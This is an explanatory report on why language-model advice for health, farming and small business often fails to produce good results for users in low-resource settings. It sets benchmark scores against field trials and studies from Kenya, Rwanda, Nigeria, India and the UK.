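# How language model advice fails for users far from where it was evaluated

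## How model advice becomes a decision

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have used language models for advice on illness, farming and business. Since then, clinics, charities and companies in Africa and South Asia have also built services with them. An advice system consists of a language model, its instructions, its reference documents and the channel through which people use it (WhatsApp, a voice line, a medical record). One of the larger examples is FarmerChat, from the organisation Digital Green. It reaches around 1.6 million smallholder farmers in six countries, according to the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, an article co-written by Digital Green's chief executive.

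Developers mostly test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Many people who ask these models for advice live in low-resource settings, where money, trained staff, supplies or digital text in the local language are scarce. A benchmark score measures how well a model answers the benchmark's questions, but whether a farmer harvests more or a patient recovers also depends on what happens before and after the model answers.

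### Five steps from question to result

Advice reaches a result by a path of five steps:

1. The user describes a situation.
2. The model answers.
3. The user selects something from the answer.
4. The user acts on it with the means available.
5. A result follows, which someone may or may not record.

Wanjiru, an invented shopkeeper, sells cooking oil, flour and soap from a kiosk at the edge of a Kenyan town. Her sales have fallen for a month. She writes to an advice system on WhatsApp that her customers are few these days and asks how to get them back. The reply contains five suggestions: offer discounts, deliver for free, post on social media, write down what sells, and join other shopkeepers to buy stock in bulk. The advice is reasonable for a small shop, is written in simple English, and contains no false statements. A business teacher grading it as an answer to her question would give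 it a high mark.

Her message left out the cause, however. A dozen regular customers owe her money and now walk past the kiosk to avoid her. The reply therefore suited a more typical shop that too few people know about. Asking her why the customers had stopped coming would have helped her more than the five suggestions, but a model gets no credit for asking on a benchmark that scores a single answer to a single question.

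She chooses the discount because she can start it the same afternoon. She buys a bottle of oil for 180 shillings and sells it for 200, so a 5% discount takes 10 of the 20 shillings she earns on it, and she must sell twice as many bottles to make the same profit. Buying in bulk would have lowered her costs, but it takes cash on the day of purchase, and her customers still owe her that money. At the end of the month she has earned less. She keeps no books, blames a bad season and does not write again, so the people who run the advice system have a record of a polite exchange that ends with her thanks.

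The case is invented, but its details are fairly common. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a trial with Kenyan business owners and reproduces a conversation with a milk seller. The seller had raised prices after the supplier did, and lost customers. The suggestions the seller received included bulk discounts and loyalty points.

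Improving only the second step, the model's answer, can do little for the chain as a whole. Suppose that each of the first four steps goes right nine times in ten, independently of the others. All four then go right about two times in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66). A perfect model would raise that only to 0.73 if the other three steps stayed the same. Real steps are not independent, since a good answer can make a good choice easier, and a model that asks questions can correct a poor description.

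The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) divides evaluation into four similar levels. They cover whether the system performs as intended, whether people keep using the product, whether their thinking and behaviour change, and whether outcomes such as income or health improve. The first level corresponds to the model's answer, the third to the user's choices and actions, and the fourth to the result. The user's description enters mainly through the test questions the team collects, and the playbook recommends at least 30 to 50 that represent diverse interactions. If the team writes those questions itself, in full sentences that include the relevant facts, the test leaves out the stage where Wanjiru's trouble began.

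### What "far" means

A user is far from where an advice system was evaluated when its testing and use differ in any of the following ways, listed with illustrative examples.

| Difference | In the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Questions in standard written English | Voice messages that mix two languages |
| Facts of the place | Prices, diseases and crops of one country | Those of another |
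| Means to act | The scoring rule takes a laboratory or a loan for granted | The nearest laboratory is a day away |
| Skill of the user | A doctor writes the case and reads the answer | A patient does both |
| Follow-up | Someone checks every answer | Nobody learns what happened next |

A change of location often brings several of these differences at once. In *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's performance rarely carry over between places with different disease patterns, diagnostic equipment and capacity to refer patients. The paper is a commentary and does not measure how much performance is lost. For example, advice to confirm a diagnosis with a blood test may earn full marks in an evaluation but be useless to a nurse who cannot order one.

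Users can also be far from the test conditions without living in a different country. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, some of whom could consult a language model. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The country, language and health service were the same in both cases, but now an ordinary person decided what to tell the model and what to take from its answer. The participants were acting out written cases, so the figures may not carry over exactly to people with symptoms of their own. By the same definition, an accountant in Nairobi who writes fluent English, keeps careful books and can borrow from a bank may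 be closer to the test conditions than a Londoner who struggles to read the reply.

Advice may still work for users far from where the model was evaluated, but a good score no longer gives much reason to expect a good result, so somebody has to look at the result itself.

### Process and outcome

Researchers can measure the effects of advice at several points between the model's answer and the final result. A process measure describes how someone did the work, such as the quality of a clinic note. An outcome measure describes the result, such as recovery, profit or yield. The Center for Global Development reports that further training of FarmerChat's model raised its average recall, the share of correct content that it retrieved, from 0.26 to above 0.5 on one crop-advice benchmark. In a survey in Kenya, around seven in ten users reported taking practical action on the farm because of the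 advice. Recall describes the model's answers and the survey records what users remember doing, so neither measures yield. The Center presents the survey as a reason to fund randomized trials, which are now under way, rather than as a replacement for them.

Process measures are still useful because they are quick to collect, whereas a harvest takes a season and the most serious medical outcomes are too rare to count in a small study. Problems arise when readers treat process measures as a substitute for outcomes. In Kenya, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues found better clinic notes but did not establish a reduction in treatment failure (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Two judgements of the same work can also disagree. In Nigerian clinics, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) found that doctors reading notes afterwards preferred the plans made with a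 model's help, while doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*).

### How studies estimate an effect

A randomized trial assigns the advice system by chance to individuals or to whole groups, such as villages, so that later differences between those with and without it can be attributed to the system. In an observational study, the researchers do not control who uses the system. Farmers who choose to consult a chatbot may also own better phones and larger plots, and these may explain their better yields.

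In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) sorted 11,628 publications and found that only 2.5% used a strong design (randomized, controlled or prospective). None of the 43 publications whose corresponding author had an address in sub-Saharan Africa used one. That count leaves out trials in African clinics whose corresponding author works elsewhere, so it is better evidence of who leads the research than of where it takes place.

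The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean. Researchers often express an effect as a fraction of it so they can combine or compare results measured in different units. In the Kenyan business trial, monthly profit in the comparison group had a standard deviation of about 27,900 shillings after the trial began, so an effect of 0.05 standard deviations on that profit would be about 1,400 shillings a month.

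A 95% confidence interval gives a range of effects compatible with the data. More precisely, if researchers repeated a study many times and the assumptions held, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. In a 2024 working paper, Otis and colleagues estimated that the advice had an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations on an index of revenue and profit, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16. That interval includes a small loss, zero and a modest gain, so it does not prove that the advice did nothing. For wide intervals like this, Cochrane (2017), a network that reviews medical evidence, advises authors to write that a treatment "might make little or no difference" or might do harm, and to avoid the label "not significant".

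An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Bean and colleagues found that people without a language model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, with a confidence interval from 1.45 to 2.13. The ratio of their success rates is smaller than 1.76. For example, if a third of one group succeeds, its odds are 0.5, and 1.76 times that is 0.88, a success rate of about 47%, which is only 1.4 times as high. For rare events, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities. A ratio of 1 means the odds are equal, so an interval that includes 1 is consistent with no difference between the groups.

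### The average and the people in it

Let Y(1) be the result that a user would have with the advice system, and Y(0) the result that the same user would have without it. The average effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the mean over all users in the study. Nobody can observe both results for one person. Wanjiru either had the advice that month or did not. But when chance decides who receives it, the two groups resemble each other apart from the advice, up to chance differences that shrink as the groups grow, and the difference between their mean results estimates the average effect.

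The meaning of Y(0) depends on what the comparison group had instead of the advice system. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the comparison group could search the internet. The Kenyan business owners without the advice system received links to written training guides, which almost nobody used. An advice system may look good compared with such guides but poor compared with internet search.

For users of a given type x, the effect is

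E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x],

the same mean taken only over users of that type. The type might be gender, language or baseline performance, which is how well a user was doing before the study began. When this quantity varies with x, the advice system has unequal effects (the research literature calls them heterogeneous treatment effects).

Suppose half the users gain 10% in profit and the other half lose 8%. The average effect is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × (−8%) = +1%. A funder who sees only this average would conclude that the system is harmless and perhaps slightly useful, even though it leaves half the users worse off.

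The figure of +1% also gives each user's percentage change the same weight. If those who gain start with a profit of 30,000 shillings and those who lose start with 10,000, the first earn 3,000 more and the second 800 less. Total profit then rises by 5.5%, because the percentage losses apply to smaller profits.

Reporting effects by type of user is the obvious remedy, but it may require a larger trial. If users split evenly into two types whose outcomes vary by similar amounts, the uncertainty around the difference between the two effects is about twice that around the overall average effect. A trial large enough to detect an average effect may therefore be too small to show who gains and who loses. The trial also does not assign users' types at random. It can show that people with weaker businesses lose from the advice without showing that the weakness is the reason, since they may also differ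 from the others in schooling or savings.

### Older models and failures that remain

Most field trials used models from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones are now available. These may have more information about local conditions, write better in local languages and generate better questions. But they cannot supply the cash for Wanjiru's bulk order, or account for the fall in her profit if nobody reports it.

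In the medical literature that Bin Tareaf and colleagues surveyed, the median gap between a model's release and the publication of a randomized trial testing it was 21 months, among trials that named the model. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) states that model performance was "no longer the limiting factor" in such work. OpenAI sells the model, and the remark concerned a well-run private network of Kenyan clinics, so it does not settle whether performance is still a limit for a farmer whose language has little digital text.

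In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested three current models on four invented patients who opened with vague or harmless-sounding complaints. In 9 of the 12 model-patient pairings, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask questions first reduced this to 0 of 12, although the models still did not reliably draw out the decisive facts. Four cases are very few, and early advice is not always unsafe, but only the models' instructions differed between the two conditions.

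## What tests before release measure, including tests built from local questions

An advice benchmark can measure different things depending on who writes the questions, who writes the scoring rule and what information the model receives. In the oldest kind of medical test, examiners control all three. MedQA, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions in the style of the United States licensing exam for doctors. Each question gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results, then offers several answers, one of which the examiners have marked as correct. The model doesn't have to find out anything about the patient, and the options always include the right answer.

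### From exam questions to graded conversations

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) includes the same kind of exam question, but from different writers. Its 15,275 English questions and answers came from 621 contributors from more than 60 medical schools in 16 countries. The researchers told the contributing clinicians to use only African sources. The best of 30 models, GPT-4o, answered 79% of the experts' multiple-choice questions correctly, about nine percentage points below its score on MedQA. The smallest model answered 17% correctly.

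Missing knowledge of African medicine may explain some of the nine-point gap. Olatunji and colleagues point to vaccination ages, the appearance of rashes on dark skin, and cancer patients who first see a doctor much later than patients in Western countries do. But the African questions may be harder, and MedQA had been public for years, so its questions may have been in the models' training data. Missing local knowledge also doesn't easily explain why models did relatively well on questions that mentioned an African city or country, though trainees wrote most of those and may have written easier ones. Models did worse in paediatrics, infectious disease and obstetrics than in specialties such as rheumatology, which is more worrying for a rural clinic.

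HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on conversations instead of exam questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic medical scenarios in 49 languages. The model reads a conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Doctors wrote a checklist for each conversation, and a second model, GPT-4.1, decides which items the reply meets. TechRound counts 48,562 checklist items, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty for bad advice.

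Suppose a mother writes that her baby is hot and won't feed. A checklist like HealthBench's, invented here for illustration, might give 6 points for telling her to seek care today and 4 for asking the baby's age, and subtract 5 for recommending aspirin. A reply that tells her to seek care today but asks nothing would score 6 out of 10. A model can earn credit on HealthBench for asking a question, which no multiple-choice exam allows. But the test ends with the model's reply, so it doesn't include the mother's answer.

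The test covers 49 languages, but each one thinly. If the conversations were spread evenly, each language would have about 100 of them, or 2% of the test. A model whose score in one language fell from 0.6 to zero would lose only about 0.012 from its overall score. Anyone choosing a model for speakers of that language would need its score in that language, and even that would rest on about four conversations per medical specialty.

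Scores also depend on the grader. *MeditronFO* (2026), which presents a method for building clinical models, tested one of OpenAI's open models on HealthBench with a different model, Gemma-4-31B, as the grader. The score was 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI had reported for the same model at the same reasoning effort. The paper attributes the difference to a more lenient grader.

### Scores of 2026 models

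In 2025, HealthBench separated models clearly. OpenAI reported scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for its later model o3. By November 2026, the InclusionMed Collaboration (2026) had run eight models on eight shortlisted health benchmarks for *InclusionMed* and dropped HealthBench because it distinguished too little between the models. The group also dropped three tests of medical knowledge because scores had approached the maximum.

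The group kept four public tests and added a private one. Averaged over these five, 22 models scored between 17.5 and 49.1 out of 100, with Gemini 4 Argon first and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 next at 48.9. Several of the tests require a model to finish a long piece of work in a medical record or an insurance system, and two give no credit for a task unless every check passes, so the low scores don't mean that models have become worse at answering health questions. On HealthBench Professional, a harder test related to HealthBench and built from clinicians' queries, the tracking site LLM Reference lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 in July 2026.

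For these users, the gap in coverage matters more than the ranking. The InclusionMed Collaboration sorted tests by whether they represent patients and the public, health professionals or administrators, and none of the five represents patients and the public. One consists of administrative work in the United States, and another of case records from a Boston hospital. A charity choosing a model for Rwandan villages in December 2026 would learn little from the table.

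### Questions from Rwandan health workers

Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected questions from the people who would ask for the advice. They recruited 101 community health workers, who provide frontline care with narrow training, in four districts of Rwanda. At one-day workshops, the workers learned to describe a case in a fixed order: how the patient presented, the relevant history, their own assessment, what they did or recommended, and their question. Over three weeks they recorded 7,143 spoken questions in Kinyarwanda. Nurses screened the recordings and kept 5,609, including 1,133 about malaria and 802 about mothers and newborns. Linguists then corrected the transcripts and the English translations.

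Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses were paid to write answers as if they were running an advice line. Five models answered the same questions: Gemini-2-Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B. Six senior Rwandan doctors, working in two groups, used eleven five-point scales to judge the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions. The scales included agreement with medical consensus, omissions, the likelihood and severity of harm, and understanding of the local context. Within each group, two evaluators scored separately and then discussed any scores more than one point apart. They couldn't settle 18 questions, which left 506.

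Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 out of 5 and GPT-4o 4.48. All five models scored higher than the clinicians on every scale, including local context. Gemini-2 outscored the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points, with gaps from 0.38 to 1.10 across the scales. Its scores also varied less across topics. Its best and worst topics differed by 0.31 points, while the nurses' scores ranged from 4.08 on maternal and newborn health to 3.24 on family planning.

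The evaluators judged part of the sample entirely in Kinyarwanda. Meditron-70B produced nothing usable in that language. The other four models scored 0.15 points lower on average but still scored higher than the clinicians. The drop is small, and newer models may well remove it. But the models were given transcripts corrected by linguists. A voice line has no linguist to make those corrections, so speech recognition errors would add to the drop.

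A general practitioner's answer cost $5.43 and a nurse's $3.80. A model's answer cost $0.0035 in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda. The Kinyarwanda answer cost more because providers charge by the unit of text, and models break Kinyarwanda into more units. Rutunda and colleagues describe the models as over 500 times cheaper. By these figures, even a nurse's answer cost more than 800 times as much as a model's answer in Kinyarwanda, though the clinicians' fees probably included a consulting premium, and the model's price covers only the computation.

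### Kenyan vignettes, and how far to trust the lead

The models led by even more in a second local test. For *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) sampled 507 vignettes, or short cases, from a set written by 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties. They compared answers from Kenyan doctors with those of GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma. Six family physicians rated the answers without being told who or what had written them. For agreement with medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 out of 5 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. For leaving out nothing critical, the doctors averaged 2.58 and the models between 4.16 and 4.68.

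There are several reasons to discount part of this lead. The doctors and the models had different tasks. The doctors, more than half of whom had less than a year of experience, wrote as they would to a nurse who already knows the basics. The researchers told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to draw on local guidelines. The doctors' median answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. A longer answer can include more of what raters look for, and its length may show them that a model wrote it. The raters didn't find much more irrelevant content in the long answers, but a nurse reading 200 words a minute would need about five minutes to read 1,015 words. A short answer may also leave out a test because the clinic can't run it, and Mwaniki and colleagues accept that some low scores may reflect sensible use of limited resources.

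Agreement among the raters was also fairly weak. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged across the scales from 0.07 to 0.55 for the doctors' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models' answers. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, so the models' low figures are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem. Random disagreement wouldn't create a gap of a point and a half. If all six raters preferred long, orderly answers, that could explain part of the gap, and kappa wouldn't detect it.

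I would still not dismiss the lead, because it also appears when doctors work under better conditions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes asking physicians to write replies with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. A separate panel rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians' replies, and found that the model less often failed to fit its reply to local healthcare. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the result points in the same direction as the two African studies, which outside researchers conducted. A community health worker at night may have no doctor to ask, and the model's lead over her own guess would probably be larger.

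A score means little outside its own test. GPT-4o, which the Rwandan doctors rated at 4.48 out of 5, scored 32.0% on HealthBench. The two tests used different questions and different scoring methods. The doctors rated their general impression of quality, while HealthBench scored answers against a list of specific items. Local scoring rules can also start from official documents. For example, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) drew their questions from Kenya's national clinical guidelines in *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*.

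### The same question asked again

The Rwandan researchers took only one answer per language from each model for each question, so a mean score of 4.5 doesn't show whether another worker with nearly the same case would get equally good advice. Researchers at Google measured this kind of consistency on much simpler tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 short problems that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They grouped the problems into 136 families of four close variants. They gave each problem to a model six times, then calculated the chance of a correct answer on a single try and the chance of getting all four variants in a family right four times each (16 correct answers).

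The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the problems correctly on a single try. Their chance of getting all 16 right averaged 85.8%. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular problems. Averaged over 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from problems a model failed on all six tries, and the other half from problems it sometimes got right.

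Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any error had errors in only one of the four variants. A developer who tested only the other three would have seen no errors. Smaller models did far worse. GPT-6 Luna scored 74.8% on a single try but 25.6% on all 16, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 68.7% and 18.6%. Small models are cheap and some can run without a connection, so they appeal to services with little money.

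These percentages are not error rates for advice, because Kelly and colleagues kept only problems that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text-only families, the nine best models got all 16 right 83% to 97% of the time. But 8% of the wrong answers do seem relevant to advice. In those cases, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had changed, or it accepted a false premise. Wanjiru's debtors would have been a detail of that kind if she had mentioned them.

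Models are also inconsistent on harder, medical tasks. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test in which models work inside patient records, GPT-5.5 succeeded on all three attempts at 28% of the tasks, and the next best models did so at 18%.

### Which steps the tests cover

The table sets the tests against the five steps from question to result, with the last three steps in one column.

| Test | User's description | Model's answer | Choice, action and result |
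|---|---|---|---|
| AfriMed-QA exam questions | Left out: the question contains the full case | One option, right or wrong | Left out |
| HealthBench | In part: realistic messages, fixed in advance | Doctors' checklist, applied by a model | Left out |
| Rwandan questions | In part: health workers' own cases, after training and screening | Senior doctors' ratings | Only the doctors' guess at possible harm |
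| Kenyan vignettes | In part: nurses' own cases, after screening | Family physicians' ratings | Only the physicians' guess at possible harm |
| Humanity's First Exam | Left out, though the wording varies | Correct answer, over repeated tries | Left out |

AfriMed-QA includes a separate set of 10,000 consumer questions, which is the part closest to the choice a user faces. Contributors read a prompt, for instance about a roommate with stomach pain, and wrote what they would ask a local doctor. People without medical training then rated the answers and preferred the models' to the clinicians', which were shorter. The raters did not have the medical problems described and had nothing to decide, so their ratings measure which answers people like to read.

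The gap in the last column matters because benchmark scores did not predict how well people did with the same models in the British trial by Bean and colleagues. Agweyu and colleagues could not establish that patients in Kenyan clinics recovered more often.

The first column is easier to fill, and the Rwandan researchers did more than most to fill it. They wanted to know how well models could serve health workers, so they trained the workers to give complete descriptions. Nurses then rejected recordings that lacked information a clinician would need, departed from the taught format or were inaudible. They rejected 1,534 recordings, more than a fifth of the total, without noting which reason applied. A live service would have had to answer those workers too.

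## What is lost when users describe their problem

Bean and colleagues, mainly at the University of Oxford, let people describe a medical problem however well or badly they could, without screening out incomplete descriptions. They then traced how much of the right answer remained.

### The Oxford trial, stage by stage

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant received one or two of ten medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a very severe headache at the cinema with friends. Each scenario also described the patient's daily life, habits and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered, as a real patient would.

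Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose the service the patient needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario. Naming any one of them counted as success.

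The table gives the share of cases in which a relevant condition appeared at each stage. Each figure rests on 600 responses.

| Model | Model given the full scenario | Model's side of the conversation | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

Averaged over the models, the share fell by 26 percentage points when a person described the case, and by at least another 34 between the model's replies and the person's final answer. The larger loss therefore came after the model had named something relevant. A buyer who looked only at the full-scenario results would have ranked Command R+ lowest, though it came first in conversation, a lead that chance could explain.

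The two losses are partly connected, because a fuller description might have given participants a shorter and better list of conditions to choose from. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose from the suggestions only slightly better than chance. The first two columns also differ in more than the description, because the researchers asked the models outright for relevant conditions, while a participant might have asked only whether to see a doctor.

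Participants in all four groups chose the right service about 43% of the time, and using a model made no clear difference. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The models on their own averaged 56.3%, so many people would have received the wrong advice about where to go even if they had described their problem perfectly. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

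### What people left out

The researchers closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people mainly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the range of useful replies. One participant seems to have deliberately withheld a fact to test the model's suggestions against it.

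The models also made mistakes. Twice, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In another conversation, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and also Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, although every participant lived in the United Kingdom. A service that operates in one country can prevent this error by putting the right number in the model's instructions, but a general chatbot has to infer the user's country or ask.

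Two people described the headache scenario to GPT-4o in very similar terms, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Emergency care was the correct advice, because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model. But only the user sent to emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of such a bleed. If that detail explains the difference, the model used it correctly but failed to ask the other user about it.

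### Two cheaper tests that missed the problem

Trials with people are slow, so developers would like a faster test that predicts their results. Bean and colleagues tried two such tests. For the first, they selected 236 MedQA exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' success rate. The two were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

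They then replaced the participants with a second copy of a language model, which they gave the scenario and told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their answers were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right service or all chose a wrong one. Where simulated patients did 10 points better on the choice of service, real participants did only 2 to 3 points better on average. How well simulated patients named conditions had no relationship to how well real participants did.

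A more realistic simulator might do better, but developers would first have to check it against real users. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) tested two models by having them help simulated users with mathematics and programming problems. Which model appeared better, and by how much, depended on the collection of conversations used to train the simulated users. This matters for a service in Kenya or Bihar if few of the conversations in the simulator's training data come from people like the service's users.

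### Models that ask first

The Oxford trial tested 2024 models in a rich country. No one appears to have published a direct repeat with 2026 models or in a poorer country. The closest large study with real symptoms, from Google, suggests that part of the first loss is avoidable.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 US users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom checker. One version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a final list of possible diagnoses. Among participants who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the interviewing versions included that diagnosis in their top five in 72% to 78% of cases. The paper reports that interviewing improved accuracy by about 28% on average over the user-led version. Interviews that followed the standard questions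 medical students learn did about as well as those in which the system chose its own. People also seem to like such interviews. In a study of 130 people, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that participants preferred a chatbot that asked for context to the standard model.

The Fitbit study evaluated the system's list of five items but not whether people then picked the right one, which is the step where the Oxford participants lost the most. About 40,000 people enrolled in the Fitbit study, but only a third completed a conversation. The rest may have had no symptoms to report or given up. Someone paying for each minute of a call might give up sooner.

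Newer models handle patients' own language well when the facts are in the message. In a widely reported test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) tested five newer models on a partial version of that test. On one asthma case, three of the models were right 0% to 24% of the time when they had to answer with a letter from A to D, and always right when they could answer in their own words. On messages written as a patient might write them, the models chose the right level of urgency in 70.1% of trials, compared with 63.6% under exam-like rules. They never missed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

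However, the researchers knew the diagnosis when they wrote those messages. Hua and colleagues included a patient with the same emergency who at first mentioned only vomiting and guessed it was food poisoning. None of the three models asked in its first reply about long-term illness or regular medicines, which would have revealed the diabetes and a skipped insulin dose. When instructed to ask questions first, one of the three asked about these. The patient with chest pain fared better because all three models responded to the mention of chest pain with questions and warnings. A patient who plays down a symptom therefore gets fewer of the questions that would reveal how serious it is.

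*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes this weakness to training. A model learns to continue text, which gives it no practice in noticing what the text leaves out, and further training then rewards replies that people find helpful. The Fitbit results count against the strong form of this argument, since instructions alone made a fairly old model interview people usefully. But questioning won't help if the user doesn't know the answer, as when a patient is asked for a blood pressure reading and has never had one taken.

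### Facts left in earlier conversations

Sometimes the user has already mentioned the missing fact in an earlier conversation. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The histories contained 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from a different company, rated the safety of the replies and put about a fifth of the conversations in a high-risk band.

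For 5,657 of the conversations, the user had revealed something relevant to their health in an earlier one. The researchers gave the rating model a profile built from these disclosures and had it rescore the replies. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe fell into the high-risk band. Fitness advice changed the most; its high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points in each country. Fasting or heavy lifting is harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery.

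A model produced these ratings, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did not observe anyone's health. Giving the rating model a list of the user's illnesses may also make it stricter in general, although the list did raise some scores. ChatGPT may not have had the earlier conversations available when it answered. If so, the problem is more that the service starts each conversation without the user's history than that the model has poor judgement. A clinic or charity can fix that by keeping a short record for each user, though users would lose some privacy.

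The high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 and fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. This is weak evidence that newer models give worse advice, because the researchers scored each conversation by its riskiest reply. If people have longer conversations with newer models, each conversation has more chances to include a risky reply.

The volunteers also asked about other people's health. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about a dependant, such as a child, compared with 1% of men's. A mother can report a fever or a cough, but she can't feel the child's pain or say exactly where it is, so part of her description is guesswork.

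### A question asked by telephone

Answers to farming questions also depend on facts that the farmer may not think to mention. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five advice systems that charities, research institutes and companies developed in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, mostly between late 2023 and early 2025. The project's agronomists found it difficult to write test questions with a single correct answer. The right advice on fertiliser, for instance, depends on what grew on the plot before and how much the farmer has already applied.

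Many of these farmers can't type the question at all, or can't type it in a language the model handles well. The systems therefore accept speech, and the question passes through several programs before the language model receives it. The report follows a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who is waiting for late rains and asks in Swahili when to plant:

1. A speech recognition model turns her recording into Swahili text.
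2. A translation model turns the Swahili into English.
3. Another program classifies the question as one about beans that needs a weather forecast, and fetches the forecast.
4. The language model finds planting advice in a collection of agricultural documents and writes a reply in English.
5. The translation model turns the reply into Swahili.
6. A speech synthesis model reads it aloud.

When a system transcribes and translates a spoken question before searching its documents, an error in either step changes the question itself. Some Hindi speakers pronounce "mushroom" as "mushraum". Speech recognition transcribed this as the similar-sounding "machchharon", translation turned that into "mosquitoes", and the system searched for the wrong thing. Paddy, the rice crop, can be spelled "dhaan" or "dhan" in Latin letters, and two of the best translation models sometimes mistook it for a word meaning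 money.

A farmer who asks about mushrooms and gets an answer about mosquitoes knows that something went wrong. But if the system mishears the age of her crop or drops a "not", she may not notice, because the reply can still sound sensible. These examples come from Hindi, which language technology covers well.

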